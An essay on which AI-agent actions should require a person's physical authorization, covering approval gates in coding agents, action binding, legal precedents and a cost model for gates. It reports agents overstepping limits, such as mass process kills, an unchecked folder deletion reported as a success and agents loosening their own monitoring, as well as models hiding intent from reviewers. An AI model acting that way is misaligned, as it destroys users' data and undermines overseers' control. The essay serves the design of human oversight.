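# Which actions by an AI agent should require physical human presence to authorize

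## What physical authorization is and why agents raise the question

Physical authorization is a rule that an action cannot go ahead until a person physically does something at a device or a place. The person might touch a small key in the side of a laptop, walk to a locked room, or sit down with colleagues who each carry part of what the action needs. The idea is older than computers, but AI agents have made it a practical question for ordinary software. An agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, such as editing files, sending messages, buying things and changing the servers that a company's customers depend on. It often works without a person watching and can take hundreds of steps during a lunch break, so somebody has to decide which steps should wait for physical authorization.

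### Between the decision and the act

A language model only produces text. When it works as an agent, some of that text consists of tool calls, which use a fixed format to name a tool and its inputs, such as a command to run or a file to send and the address to send it to. A separate, ordinary program carries out each call and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next call. Because a tool call to delete a folder comes before the deletion, another program can pause the process between the two. An approval gate is a point where the action stops until a person, called the approver, allows it. The approver can also refuse.

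Most actions by an AI agent don't require anyone's approval. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where it can read files, change those in certain folders and run local commands. It normally has to request permission to do anything outside the sandbox, even to fetch a web page. OpenAI's developer documentation lists three policies: Codex requests permission for every command outside a trusted set, only for actions outside the sandbox, or never. A separate setting determines whether the user or a second AI agent answers the requests.

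Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the order of checks in the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent product. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, run immediately. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them afterwards through version control. Nearly everything else (shell commands, web requests, work outside the folder) goes to a classifier, a model used only to allow or block actions.

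In both products the gate is part of the agent's own software, and the user can usually turn it off. A bank or cloud provider can also impose a gate by refusing any order that arrives without an approval, and settings on the user's laptop don't affect that gate. But the bank or provider doesn't see the person approve the order, so it needs a way to check the approval remotely.

A digital signature can show that an approver authorized a specific action. The approver has two linked numbers, a secret key *s* and a public key *p*. A device uses *s* and a message *m* to compute a short string, σ = Sign(*s*, *m*). Anyone with *p* can then run Verify(*p*, *m*, σ) to check the signature. In practice, nobody can produce a σ that passes without *s*, and changing even one character of *m*, such as adding a zero to a payment, makes the check fail. What the signature proves depends on *m*. If *m* is the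 full text of an action, the signature is valid only for that action, which is called action binding. If *m* is the random string that a website sends at login, the signature shows that someone with the secret key logged in, but not what happened afterwards. A security key is a small device that holds *s* and signs a request only after a person touches it.

### Who is this, and may this be done?

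That difference in *m* is the difference between authentication and authorization. Authentication establishes who somebody is, while authorization settles whether a particular action may happen. People confuse the two because, for most of the history of computing, the same person did both at about the same time. A bank customer, for example, logs in and then presses "pay" herself a minute later.

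When an agent acts in a person's session, verifying that person's identity doesn't establish that they approved the action. Suppose an engineer logs in at nine with her security key, and at three the agent working in her session sends an order to delete the backups. Every identity check passes because the session is hers and the key was genuine, even though she knows nothing about the deletion.

An older login practice, which the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, calls "authentication intent", requires users to take a step such as pressing a button to confirm that they mean to log in. This is meant to stop malware on a person's own machine from logging in for an attacker without the person noticing. An agent is not malware, but it is in a similar position because it runs on the user's machine and can reach whatever the user has open. The button press is therefore a natural safeguard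 to borrow for agents, as long as it confirms the action and not just the login.

"Human approval" covers acts that take very different amounts of time and effort. The easiest is a click in an app, perhaps on a phone while traveling. A click alone is weak evidence that a person approved, because software can send the same message and an agent that controls the screen can press the button. A touch on a security key is harder to fake, because the key requires physical contact that the laptop can't replace with a message. It takes seconds if the key is within reach. A visit to a room takes minutes or hours, and adds door locks, cameras and a walk during which people sometimes change their minds.

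The top level is a meeting of keyholders, approvers who each hold a physical device, card or key needed for the action. The meeting can enforce a two-person rule, under which two authorized people must take part, or a larger quorum, under which at least *k* of *n* keyholders must. It is called a key ceremony if the keyholders create or use an important cryptographic key, following a script in front of witnesses who record what happens. Getting the right people into one room may take days. The term "physical presence" covers the touch and every level above it, but not a click, even by a senior person.

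### What presence adds

Presence can do four things for a rule, and they are of very unequal strength.

The most reliable benefit of physical authorization is that software alone cannot perform the physical act, even when the approver is tired or careless. An agent that has found a password or an open session still cannot touch a hardware key. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the common standard for such keys, explains that nobody can copy or extract a key's secret remotely. The agent would therefore have to get a person to touch the key.

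Requiring physical presence also limits how fast an agent can act, but the limit depends on how much a single touch covers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident inside the company in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs) and had queued deletions that would have torn down hundreds of GPUs' worth of running training jobs. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. If a rule had required a touch for each pod, at five seconds a touch, the job would have taken nearly three hours, and someone would surely have questioned it. One touch for the whole command would have taken five seconds. A loosely defined action class (the group of actions that one rule treats alike) removes most of the limit, and a standing approval (a permission given once that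 covers later actions) removes the rest.

Physical authorization can also link an approval to a named person, which is what vendors mostly sell. In March 2026 the key maker Yubico announced a scheme with IBM and the login company Auth0. According to IT Brief's *Yubico, IBM & Auth0 add human checks to AI actions* (2026), IBM's agents run the workflow, Auth0 sends out an approval request for each high-risk step, and a person must use a physical key before that step can proceed. Routine tasks continue without human involvement. Examples of high-risk steps include large payments, releasing code to live systems, taking on a new supplier, and security responses that would make a system unavailable. One goal of *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a more recent technical design, is for a named human to approve every high-risk action, possibly on a different device from the one the agent runs on. Having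 a named approver is useful to an auditor, and people are probably more careful when their name goes on the record. But the record names the key's owner, even if a colleague borrowed the key and gave the approval.

The last function is to give the approver a moment for judgement. Most people have this function in mind when they call for a human in the loop, but it is the weakest, because a gate can't ensure that the approver uses that moment well. In an Anthropic test with 1,053 paid testers, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands at on-screen prompts, while an automated check caught 89%.

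Touching a security key does not show that the person understood what they were approving. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report that users approve commands without fully grasping the consequences because they lack the expertise, are tired of reviewing, or both. A security key would not remedy the lack of expertise. Yubico holds that its scheme shows that the correct individual approved the action and supports "non-repudiation", meaning that the approver cannot later deny the approval. This is a fair claim about the key but too strong a claim about the person, because someone who touched the key while looking at a misleading summary did not knowingly approve the action. Gervais (2026), in *What proof of human presence must mean when AI agents ask*, takes the stricter view that proof of presence must link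 a deliberate approval to a specific action. Action binding ties the approval to a specific action, but it does not ensure that the approval is deliberate.

A touch also doesn't show that the person was free to refuse. A junior employee whose manager is waiting for the release, and who has seen others suffer for delaying one, will produce the same signature as someone who spent an hour weighing the decision. A rule that names an approver but gives them no protected way to refuse provides the first three functions but not the fourth. The first three are sometimes enough, depending on whether the main fear is runaway software or a bad decision.

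### Fewer prompts and more keys

In 2026 coding agents moved away from asking people for approval. Before that, an agent would normally stop many times a day and wait for the user to press "approve". Some users avoided these prompts. According to Anthropic's announcement, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were starting in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which is close to allowing everything.

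OpenAI's answer, released in April, was Auto-review. When Codex needs to act outside its sandbox, a separate agent reviews the request in place of the user, weighing what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely damage. OpenAI's documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that the sandbox's limits stay the same. Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under the old arrangement. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven, after which Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

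Anthropic made the same change on a larger scale. From August 14, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans ran in auto mode by default, and in October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans. Enterprise customers have had more time to decide. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

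Neither company presents its check as a full substitute for people. Anthropic's engineers tested theirs on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted, and it let through 17% of them. In most of the misses they examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The sample is small, but this kind of error matters because a bound signature can settle whether a person agreed to a specific action. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving actions it should have refused, and they warn against relying on it to stop a model that is strategically hiding its intent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems) themselves.

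While prompts were disappearing from everyday work, hardware was arriving for higher-stakes actions. Burt (2026), in *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity*, reports that the company Token introduced fingerprint authentication for agents and that another company, Proof, was developing signed authorization. In February, NIST addressed standards in a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

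The best-known requirement is in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that gives vetted security researchers models with fewer restrictions. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced an account setting that disables passwords, tightens account recovery and shortens sessions. The setting became compulsory from June 1 for individual members with access to the most capable and permissive models. At first, members could store their passkey (a secret key that replaces a password) in software, but from September 1 they must keep it on a physical device. Members who do not comply return to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The article also distinguishes the key from the government ID check that members complete first. The ID check ties a real person to the account, and the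 key protects the account at each later login.

OpenAI's hardware-key rule covers only the login. The key signs the website's random string, a session opens, and the rule requires no further touch for anything an agent then does in that session. This is a good defense against account theft, which is what OpenAI built it for, but it does nothing about an agent that goes wrong in its rightful owner's account. OpenAI turned to automation for that risk. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which announces the hardware rule for individual accounts in Daybreak, OpenAI's cyber-access scheme, also urges customers who run Codex with full access to switch to auto-review, in which a model watches the agent's actions.

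That is probably the right order for most actions. At ten seconds a touch, the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot would have taken somebody two hours, and by the end of the first hour that person would have been approving them with little thought. But the three cases that did reach a person are not necessarily the ones that should require a key. They reached a person because the reviewer had refused something and Codex had found no way around the refusal. An order to wipe a database might never be among them, since Auto-review can approve a risky action when the user has explicitly requested it, and a request reads the same whether the account's owner typed it or somebody else did at her unlocked laptop. Because a person's attention is scarce, a rule on physical presence has to select for actions that nobody could undo, including those that an automated check would pass because nothing about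 the request looks wrong.

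## Actions that law and long practice already reserve for people

Lawmakers and engineers have already decided that a person must take part in a few actions. Anyone drafting a rule for agents should look for these requirements first, because a company can't waive a legal duty just because its automated checks are good. The existing duties are also useful models, since their drafters had to settle who acts, what that person does and what counts as proof. The four cases below concern face recognition, addictive medicines, nuclear weapons and the security chips in ordinary computers. They differ in whether the person must be physically present and whether the person must exercise judgment.

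### Two people to confirm a face

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies somebody by comparing, say, a face on a camera with a database of faces. The deployer (the organization using the system) may not act or make any decision based on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires these people to have "the necessary competence, training and authority". The company that supplies the system must build in measures that enforce the double check, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both.

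Suppose a stadium uses such a system, where other law allows it, to spot banned fans, and an agent handles the alerts. The agent can show a match to two reviewers, but it can't lock a turnstile or send a guard until both confirm it, because either step would be an action based on the match. The duty doesn't cover one-to-one checks, which only confirm that somebody is who they claim to be, because the definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu excludes them. A fingerprint reader on an approver's security key, for example, doesn't trigger the duty.

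The rule exists because an incorrect match can harm the person identified, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73* (part of the Act's explanatory preamble). The recital also keeps the burden low by allowing both reviewers to work for the same organization and one of them to be the system's operator. An automatic log entry for each verification could be enough, but under the European Commission's *Article 12*, the log must identify the people who verified the match.

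Two trained employees who each check the match and click "confirm" at separate desks would therefore probably comply. The article doesn't require them to go anywhere or touch a security key. But software can click too, so a deployer who wants the log to prove that people confirmed the match has to keep agents out of the reviewers' accounts or add a security key that reviewers must touch.

The two-person check doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Those are probably the fields where a wrong match does the most damage. Police still may not take a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the output of after-the-fact identification, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 26(10)*, and the European Commission's *Recital 35* sets out the same principle for live identification. The word "solely"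 may allow such a decision if a single officer confirms the match or other evidence supports it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, kept the wording of Article 14 of the Act but postponed its application to this kind of system until December 2, 2027. Lawmakers cited delays in the technical standards and in setting up national oversight bodies. For systems already on the market or in use by that date, the duty applies only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A private operator that installs a system in November 2027 and never substantially redesigns it could therefore avoid the double check indefinitely.

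### One person to sign, two to change who can sign

American prescribing rules describe the act of approval in much more detail. The Drug Enforcement Administration's *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances* (2010) set the conditions for electronically prescribing controlled substances, which are drugs, such as opioids and stimulants, that US law restricts because people abuse them. The current text, *Electronic Prescriptions* in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), breaks signing into steps.

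The software first displays the patient's name, the drug, its strength and quantity, the directions, any refills and the prescriber's details. The prescriber marks the prescription as ready to sign. With these details still on screen, the software shows a notice that completing the next step is a legal signature, which only the named prescriber may give. The prescriber then authenticates with two of three factors: something they know, such as a password; a biometric, such as a fingerprint; and a hard token, a device separate from the computer. The software then digitally signs and archives the record. Any later change to the required details cancels the prescription.

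A doctor who is already logged in must authenticate again to sign a prescription. This is action binding, and federal regulators required it years before anyone needed it for AI agents. European payment rules similarly tie authentication to the amount and the payee.

The rules don't always require a physical device, since a password and a fingerprint together are enough. A prescriber who uses a hard token must keep sole possession of it and may not let a nurse or anyone else sign with it. A prescriber who fails to secure the token can lose the federal registration needed to prescribe these drugs. Prescribers must report a lost or stolen token within one business day of discovering the loss, and one who doesn't may be held responsible for every prescription that somebody else writes with it. The main worry is the diversion of legal drugs into illegal use.

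The rules for giving someone permission to sign prescriptions are stricter than the rules for signing them. In a small practice, one designated person enters the change that lets a colleague sign, and a second person, who must be registered with the agency, activates it using their own two-factor authentication. In a hospital, two people approve the list of prescribers, then one person in a separate department enters the permissions and another person there activates them. The extra caution makes sense because someone wrongly given permission can keep issuing prescriptions until somebody notices, which puts more drugs at risk than a single false prescription would.

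Under these rules, an AI system that renews prescriptions can do much of the preparation but can't sign. The regulation lets a prescriber's "agent", in the legal sense of someone who acts for another, enter the data. Software probably doesn't count as such an agent, but the prescriber must complete the same signing steps whoever or whatever filled in the form. A product with an "autonomous mode" that skipped those steps would not produce a valid prescription. The prescriber is also responsible for any errors in the data the agent entered.

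The rules limit how many renewals one signature can cover. A prescriber can sign several prescriptions with a single authentication only if they are all for the same patient, and only after marking each one as ready. If an AI system prepared one renewal for each of sixty patients, the prescriber would have to sign sixty times, which would take twenty minutes at twenty seconds each. A single signature for all sixty would be quicker, but one careless approval could then affect every patient.

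For the less tightly restricted drugs, in Schedules III to V, the prescriber can authorize a stated number of refills in advance when signing the prescription. An AI system could arrange those refills without a new prescription, but once they ran out it would have to return to the prescriber. These signing rules don't cover medicines that aren't controlled substances, such as most blood pressure tablets, so whether software may renew them without a doctor depends on other law.

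None of this shows that the doctor read the screen. The rules put the relevant information in front of the doctor and hold the doctor responsible, which is probably as much as a signing procedure can do. The rules also require the software to analyze its audit trail every day and send each prescriber a monthly log of the controlled prescriptions issued in their name, so that a doctor has a chance to spot one they never signed.

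### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have clearly endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but they have been vague about what it requires. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) contains almost the same sentence, which is significant because the two governments' accounts of the meeting differ on many other subjects.

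Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He presented it as a first step in addressing a long-term strategic risk (WUTC, 2024). The step was small because the published sentence doesn't define "human control", name the person who must exercise it, or give either country a way to check on the other.

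Congress went a little further in the defense act for fiscal year 2025. Section 1638, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The act doesn't define the phrase, but the natural reading is that nothing happens unless people act. A system that would launch unless somebody stopped it would violate that principle, even if an attentive officer were able to stop it. The principle applies to the steps that follow the decision covered by the Lima statement. Missile crews also apply their own two-person rule to those steps.

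The section is weaker than some of its supporters suggest. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop it, writes in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it ensures final authorization stays firmly under human control. But the section states a policy using the verb "should" and contains no penalty or test of compliance. It also supports the use of AI in early warning networks and planning. A president could therefore make the decision personally, based on a warning produced by AI, and still satisfy the principle of positive human action.

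Congress may adopt a firmer rule. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft omits a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, which one senator had proposed separately. The bill was apparently still pending on October 6, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the leaders of both armed services committees.

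For autonomous weapons more generally, the Pentagon already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that Liang notes has lacked a clear definition. The Senate draft tries to define it by requiring that operators be able to supervise the system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it fails. The system would also have to give them adequate monitoring data and record how it selected targets. A company policy that requires "appropriate human oversight" of agents would probably need a similar list, because an auditor can't check the phrase on its own.

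### Someone at the machine

The oldest use of the term "physical presence" in this field comes from engineering practice rather than statute. Most modern business computers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or equivalent part of the processor that protects cryptographic keys and records which software ran during startup. Engineers call it a root of trust because disk encryption and other protections depend on it. Clearing the TPM erases keys it has created, and an owner without a recovery key may permanently lose the encrypted data.

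The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the standard for TPM security chips, defined a way to require a person at the machine to clear the chip or make some other changes to it. Usually, a program in the operating system can only leave a request. When the computer next restarts, its firmware (the built-in software that runs first) displays the request and waits for somebody to press a particular key. If nobody does, the chip stays as it was. An agent that works inside the operating system can't answer the prompt, because the operating system hasn't loaded yet.

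The keypress provides much less information than a doctor's signature. It doesn't show who pressed the key, whether they had authority or whether they understood the message, so a thief holding the laptop would pass. The check is meant to stop software and distant attackers. It does that well on laptops but can fail on servers, many of which have remote management hardware that lets an administrator type at the startup prompt from another city. On those servers, the keypress shows only that a person or program had access to the remote console. An organization that relies on this check has to keep its agents away from those consoles.

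Owners can also turn off the confirmation for some requests, which is convenient for a company with thousands of machines. The standard interface sensibly requires a keypress to turn it off, but software can turn it on without one.

Under the prescribing rules, withdrawing a colleague's permission to sign in a small practice takes two people, just as granting it does, even though the same rules require immediate withdrawal when a token goes missing. This has some merit, since a wrongful withdrawal could leave patients without pain relief. For most software, though, the chip designers' approach looks better. An agent that notices a stolen credential should usually be able to suspend it at once, and a person should have to restore it.

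### Judgement, possession or both

Some of these actions do grave and often irreversible harm if they go wrong, such as a wrongful detention, a dangerous drug in the wrong hands, or a nuclear strike. Others, such as adding a prescriber or clearing a security chip, change the safeguard itself. Section 1638 also covers this second kind, because its list of nuclear safeguards includes validating communications from command authorities. Without that validation, a forged order would get past everyone further down the line, however careful they were.

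The cases differ in what they require of the person. A TPM prompt requires someone to be at the keyboard but not to exercise judgement. Article 14(5) requires two people to examine a match but doesn't specify where they must be or what they must hold. A controlled prescription requires a particular professional to review the details and then prove their identity, with or without a physical device. The nuclear policies call for human control of the decision and human action in carrying it out, but leave the form of both to the military.

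So meeting one kind of requirement does little to meet another. A company could give every employee a security key and still breach Article 14(5) if two competent people had not compared the faces. Existing laws also don't settle most of what agents do. For example, none of the four cases covers an order to delete a company's backups.

Where the law does require judgement, it relies on proxies for it: training and authority in the EU rules, and a professional registration that the doctor could lose in the prescribing rules. Neither rule requires measuring how often the reviewer catches a mistake. That gap is worrying because Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. Those testers had no license at stake and no legal duty to check, so doctors and trained reviewers of facial recognition matches may well do better. But a company that copies these rules without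 the training or personal liability shouldn't expect the same results.

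## Sorting the remaining actions

Where the law doesn't specify which actions need a person's approval, the company has to decide rather than leave it to the agent. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents hold off when they shouldn't act, includes a task whose instructions go from archiving one file to permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Google's Gemini 3 Flash carried out the deletion and reported success without checking that the user meant it. Newer models may pause more often, but a rule that relies on the agent to ask for approval will fail whenever the agent doesn't ask.

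Sorting starts with a list of everything the agent could do with its tools and credentials. The person drawing up the rule then groups these actions by their effects and asks six questions about each group. Can somebody undo the actions? How much harm could they cause? Can they wait? How often do they occur? Can a person judge them from the available evidence? Do they change the agent's own permissions, monitoring or approval rules? Any action not yet classified belongs in the strictest class.

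Grouping actions by effect takes longer than grouping them by tool, but tool names are a poor guide because the same command can send code to a private company repository or to a public website. Many toolmakers label their tools, for example as "read-only" or "destructive", and *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested how far those labels help. The study sorted 536 tools by how hard their effects are to reverse. Of the 481 tools that could be compared with their makers' labels, 118 had labels that implied a different class. For 61 of these, the difference affected whether the agent would have to ask anyone.

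Waghmare and Sufi's own classes are also open to dispute. One of them reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, and the result was the same class for only 75 and a stricter one for 67. Careful people will disagree about how to classify many actions, so it helps to write the reason next to each classification.

A program then has to classify each request while the agent works. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends fixed rules for this in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. If a language model classified the requests and had read the same web pages as the agent, the same hostile text could mislead it into marking a dangerous request as low-risk.

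### What an undo leaves behind

The best single test is whether someone can undo the action, because people lose only time and money from a mistake they can reverse. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and defend software, ranks this test above every other criterion for that reason.

Waghmare and Sufi turn the test into five levels. An agent may freely take actions with no outside effect. It may take a fully restorable action if it reports it afterward. If someone could make up for the harm at a known cost, the agent needs approval or a budget agreed in advance. If recovery would take another person, an outside process or unlimited effort, the agent must ask every time. It may never take an irreversible action on its own. They count an action as fully restorable only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent's account already has the right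 to restore it, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

Even a working undo can do damage. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and somebody else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the later work in all four versions of the file tested. A merge kept the later work, but when both edits touched the same line, it stopped and a person had to resolve the conflict. Disclosure is harder to undo because deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it.

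The test also misleads because permanence is not the same as harm. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how agents handle risk, gives the example of permanently deleting cache files that nobody needs. A rule based only on whether an action can be undone would require a security key for that deletion, but would let an agent take a hospital's records offline for two hours without one, because the records would be intact afterwards.

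### Size, urgency and frequency

The greater the possible harm from an action, the more inconvenience a gate is worth. The useful measure is the worst plausible result of a single action, including the effects on everything that depends on what it touches. Anthropic graded flagged sessions of its coding agent on a scale from 0 to 10 that a company could adopt. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. Judging each action separately misses harm that builds up in small amounts. A thousand wrongful refunds of $40 would each pass under a $500 limit, so the limit needs a running total, like the "irreversibility budget" in *The Controllability Trap* (2026).

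If an action can wait, a person can be there to authorize it. Deleting old backups can nearly always wait until Monday, but cutting off an intruder can't. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time left for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If there is too little time, a person can't approve each action.

Urgency is easy to fake, though. "This must go out before five" is a standard line in payment fraud, and an agent that has read such an email may pass the deadline on to the approver without recognizing the fraud. The rule should therefore set the urgency of each class of action in advance, regardless of any deadline in the request. It should also specify what happens if nobody answers. Under AWS's guidance, the action normally stays blocked.

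Frequency matters because reviewers have limited attention. A company can spend ten minutes reviewing something that happens once a month, but not something that happens 500 times a day. Yet a frequent action isn't necessarily safe. If a payroll file goes out every Friday and always looks the same, a changed account number is easy to miss. It is better to split that class, so that an automated check passes files that match last week's and a person reviews the exceptions. *Set up two-party approvals*, from the payments company Stripe, describes another way to split a class, in which a customer requires approval only when requests exceed a set number in a given period.

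### Can the approver tell?

Requiring approval catches mistakes only if the approver can recognize them. A finance officer can compare an invoice with the purchase order, but hardly anyone can find the faulty line in a 4,000-line configuration change. AWS warns that review becomes a formality when approvers see only the proposed action, and says they should also see the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences.

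This helps, but it can also make the test misleading, because a clear explanation makes an action feel easy to judge even though the explanation came from the agent whose work is in question. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* is stricter and counts an action as verifiable only if it can be checked independently of the model that acts.

If nobody can judge an action directly, the company can often ask the approver something easier to judge. An approver may not understand a deletion script, but can read a list of the twelve databases it would delete and when each was last used, taken from the database system itself. If no such evidence exists, requiring approval adds only a delay and a record of who approved, and the money is better spent on automated tests or on limiting what the agent can reach.

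### Changes to the agent's own controls

An agent that can loosen its own controls can get around every other row of the rule. Such a change could lead to all the losses that the old controls would have prevented. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve action classes by how hard they are to undo, but it does not use that scale for changes of this kind. It calls a change to a code branch's protections "risk-amplifying" and the creation of further agents "amplifying". Restoring the old setting might take a few seconds, but that would not undo what the agent did in the meantime.

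Applied literally, this test would require physical presence for too many actions. A user who lets an agent read one more folder for an afternoon has changed its permissions, and so has an administrator who takes that access away. The rule should therefore require presence only for changes that loosen controls on the agent. Some changes are hard to classify. An agent that raises the threshold on a noisy alarm has loosened its own monitoring, even if the request is labeled routine maintenance.

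### What a gate is worth

For most action classes, a short calculation can settle whether a gate pays. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, and *q* the catch rate, which is the share of harmful actions that the approver refuses. Without a gate, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, only the harmful actions that the approver misses get through, so the expected loss falls to *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. But each request has a cost *c*, which includes the approver's time, the delay and any good actions wrongly refused. The gate is worth having when

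*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

An order to delete backups might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful and cause a $50 million loss if it is, for an expected loss of $5,000 per order. If an approver catches 13.6% of harmful orders, the rate for Anthropic's paid testers at on-screen prompts, the gate is worth $680 per order. At a catch rate of 80%, it is worth $4,000. Having two engineers spend 15 minutes each on the order, at $100 an hour, costs $50. The gate is therefore worth its cost even with poor approvers, and giving approvers better evidence could be worth another $3,320 per order.

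By contrast, for a routine edit with the same *p* and a possible loss of $2,000, the gate is worth only 16 cents at a catch rate of 80%. Ten seconds of an engineer's time costs 28 cents, and nobody catches 80% of bad edits that quickly. A five-minute review costs about $8, which is worth spending only if more than one edit in 200 is harmful.

The least reliable number here is *p*, because few companies know how often their agents do harm. The test is still useful for ranking actions. *L* differs by a factor of 25,000 between the two examples, so no plausible error in *p* would reverse their order.

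### Where the arithmetic fails

Some losses can't be credibly estimated, such as a death in a laboratory or the consequences of a hostile group obtaining a powerful model. Any value for *L* would be invented, and a large enough value would justify any gate. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues from a formal model that review can't substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible. That is slightly overstated for review before the act, which prevents the harm it catches. But it holds for the harm that review misses, and a catch rate of 80% still lets through one harmful action in five. It is usually best to give the agent no means of taking actions that risk such losses. If it must have the means, two keyholders should approve regardless of the arithmetic.

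The formula also goes wrong if an agent behaves differently when the stakes are high. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,999 are edits that would each lose $2,000 if harmful, and one is a deletion of backups that would lose $50 million. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the expected loss over the whole run is about $7,000. If the agent instead makes every edit safely but is certain to do harm on the deletion, its average harm rate is still 1 in 10,000, but the loss is $50 million. A model that hides its intentions could behave this way, and so could an honest one that has had plenty of practice at edits and none at deletions. A harm rate measured on routine work is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will handle a rare, high-stakes action.

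One gate can also lower the catch rate of the next. In Anthropic's test, people caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed, so a person placed behind the check would have caught about 5% of the dangerous commands that reached them. In the backup example, a person behind the check would be worth $28 per order, compared with $680 for a person alone. The real figure could be even lower, because people probably look less carefully when they know a check has already run. A second gate is worth more if it draws on different evidence. For instance, an automated check can read the command while the keyholder phones the team that owns the data.

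### Assigning the classes

The answers combine in a rough order. A change that loosens the agent's own controls goes straight to two keyholders, and so does an action that could cause a loss that can't be priced, if the agent must be able to take it. Small, reversible actions go to an automated check. If an action can't wait, the company has to authorize it in advance or not automate it. The cost test helps to place the rest. In the table, a remote approver is a person who answers from a phone or an account that the agent can't use.

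| Action class | Who must allow it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, drafting, and edits that version control can reverse | Automated check | Frequent, small and easy to undo |
| Refunds and payments under a daily cap | Automated check | The cap limits the loss |
| Messages to customers; updates to live systems with a tested way back | One remote approver | Outsiders see the result, but the harm is usually limited |
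| Larger payments within one employee's existing signing limit | One keyholder | Hard to recover, and a person can check them |
| Payments above that limit, or large payments to new bank details | Two keyholders | One deceived person would be enough to lose the money |
| Signing a software release | One keyholder; two if it installs itself on customers' machines | A fix arrives after the bad version has run |
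| Destroying production data that has a tested copy elsewhere | One keyholder | Recoverable, but at the cost of an outage |
| Deleting backups or a last copy | Two keyholders | Nobody can restore the data |
| Loosening an agent's permissions, monitoring or approval rules | Two keyholders | Opens the way to every other action |
| Tightening those controls, or stopping an agent | Automated check or any one person | A mistake usually costs only time |
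| Copying model weights out of secured storage | Two keyholders | Nobody can recall a copy |
| Releasing a model on the company's own servers | One keyholder | The company can withdraw it |
| Publishing a model's weights for download | Two keyholders | Nobody can recall a copy |
| A laboratory or industrial step that could injure people | One keyholder at the site; two if it endangers people outside | Someone has to look at the room |

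Several of these rows are open to dispute, starting with routine work. AWS lets agents read freely but calls for one reviewer on every low-risk change. The table leaves those changes to an automated check because a human gate on them is worth only 16 cents, less than the reviewer's time costs. AWS also warns that when every action is sent to people, they start approving without really checking.

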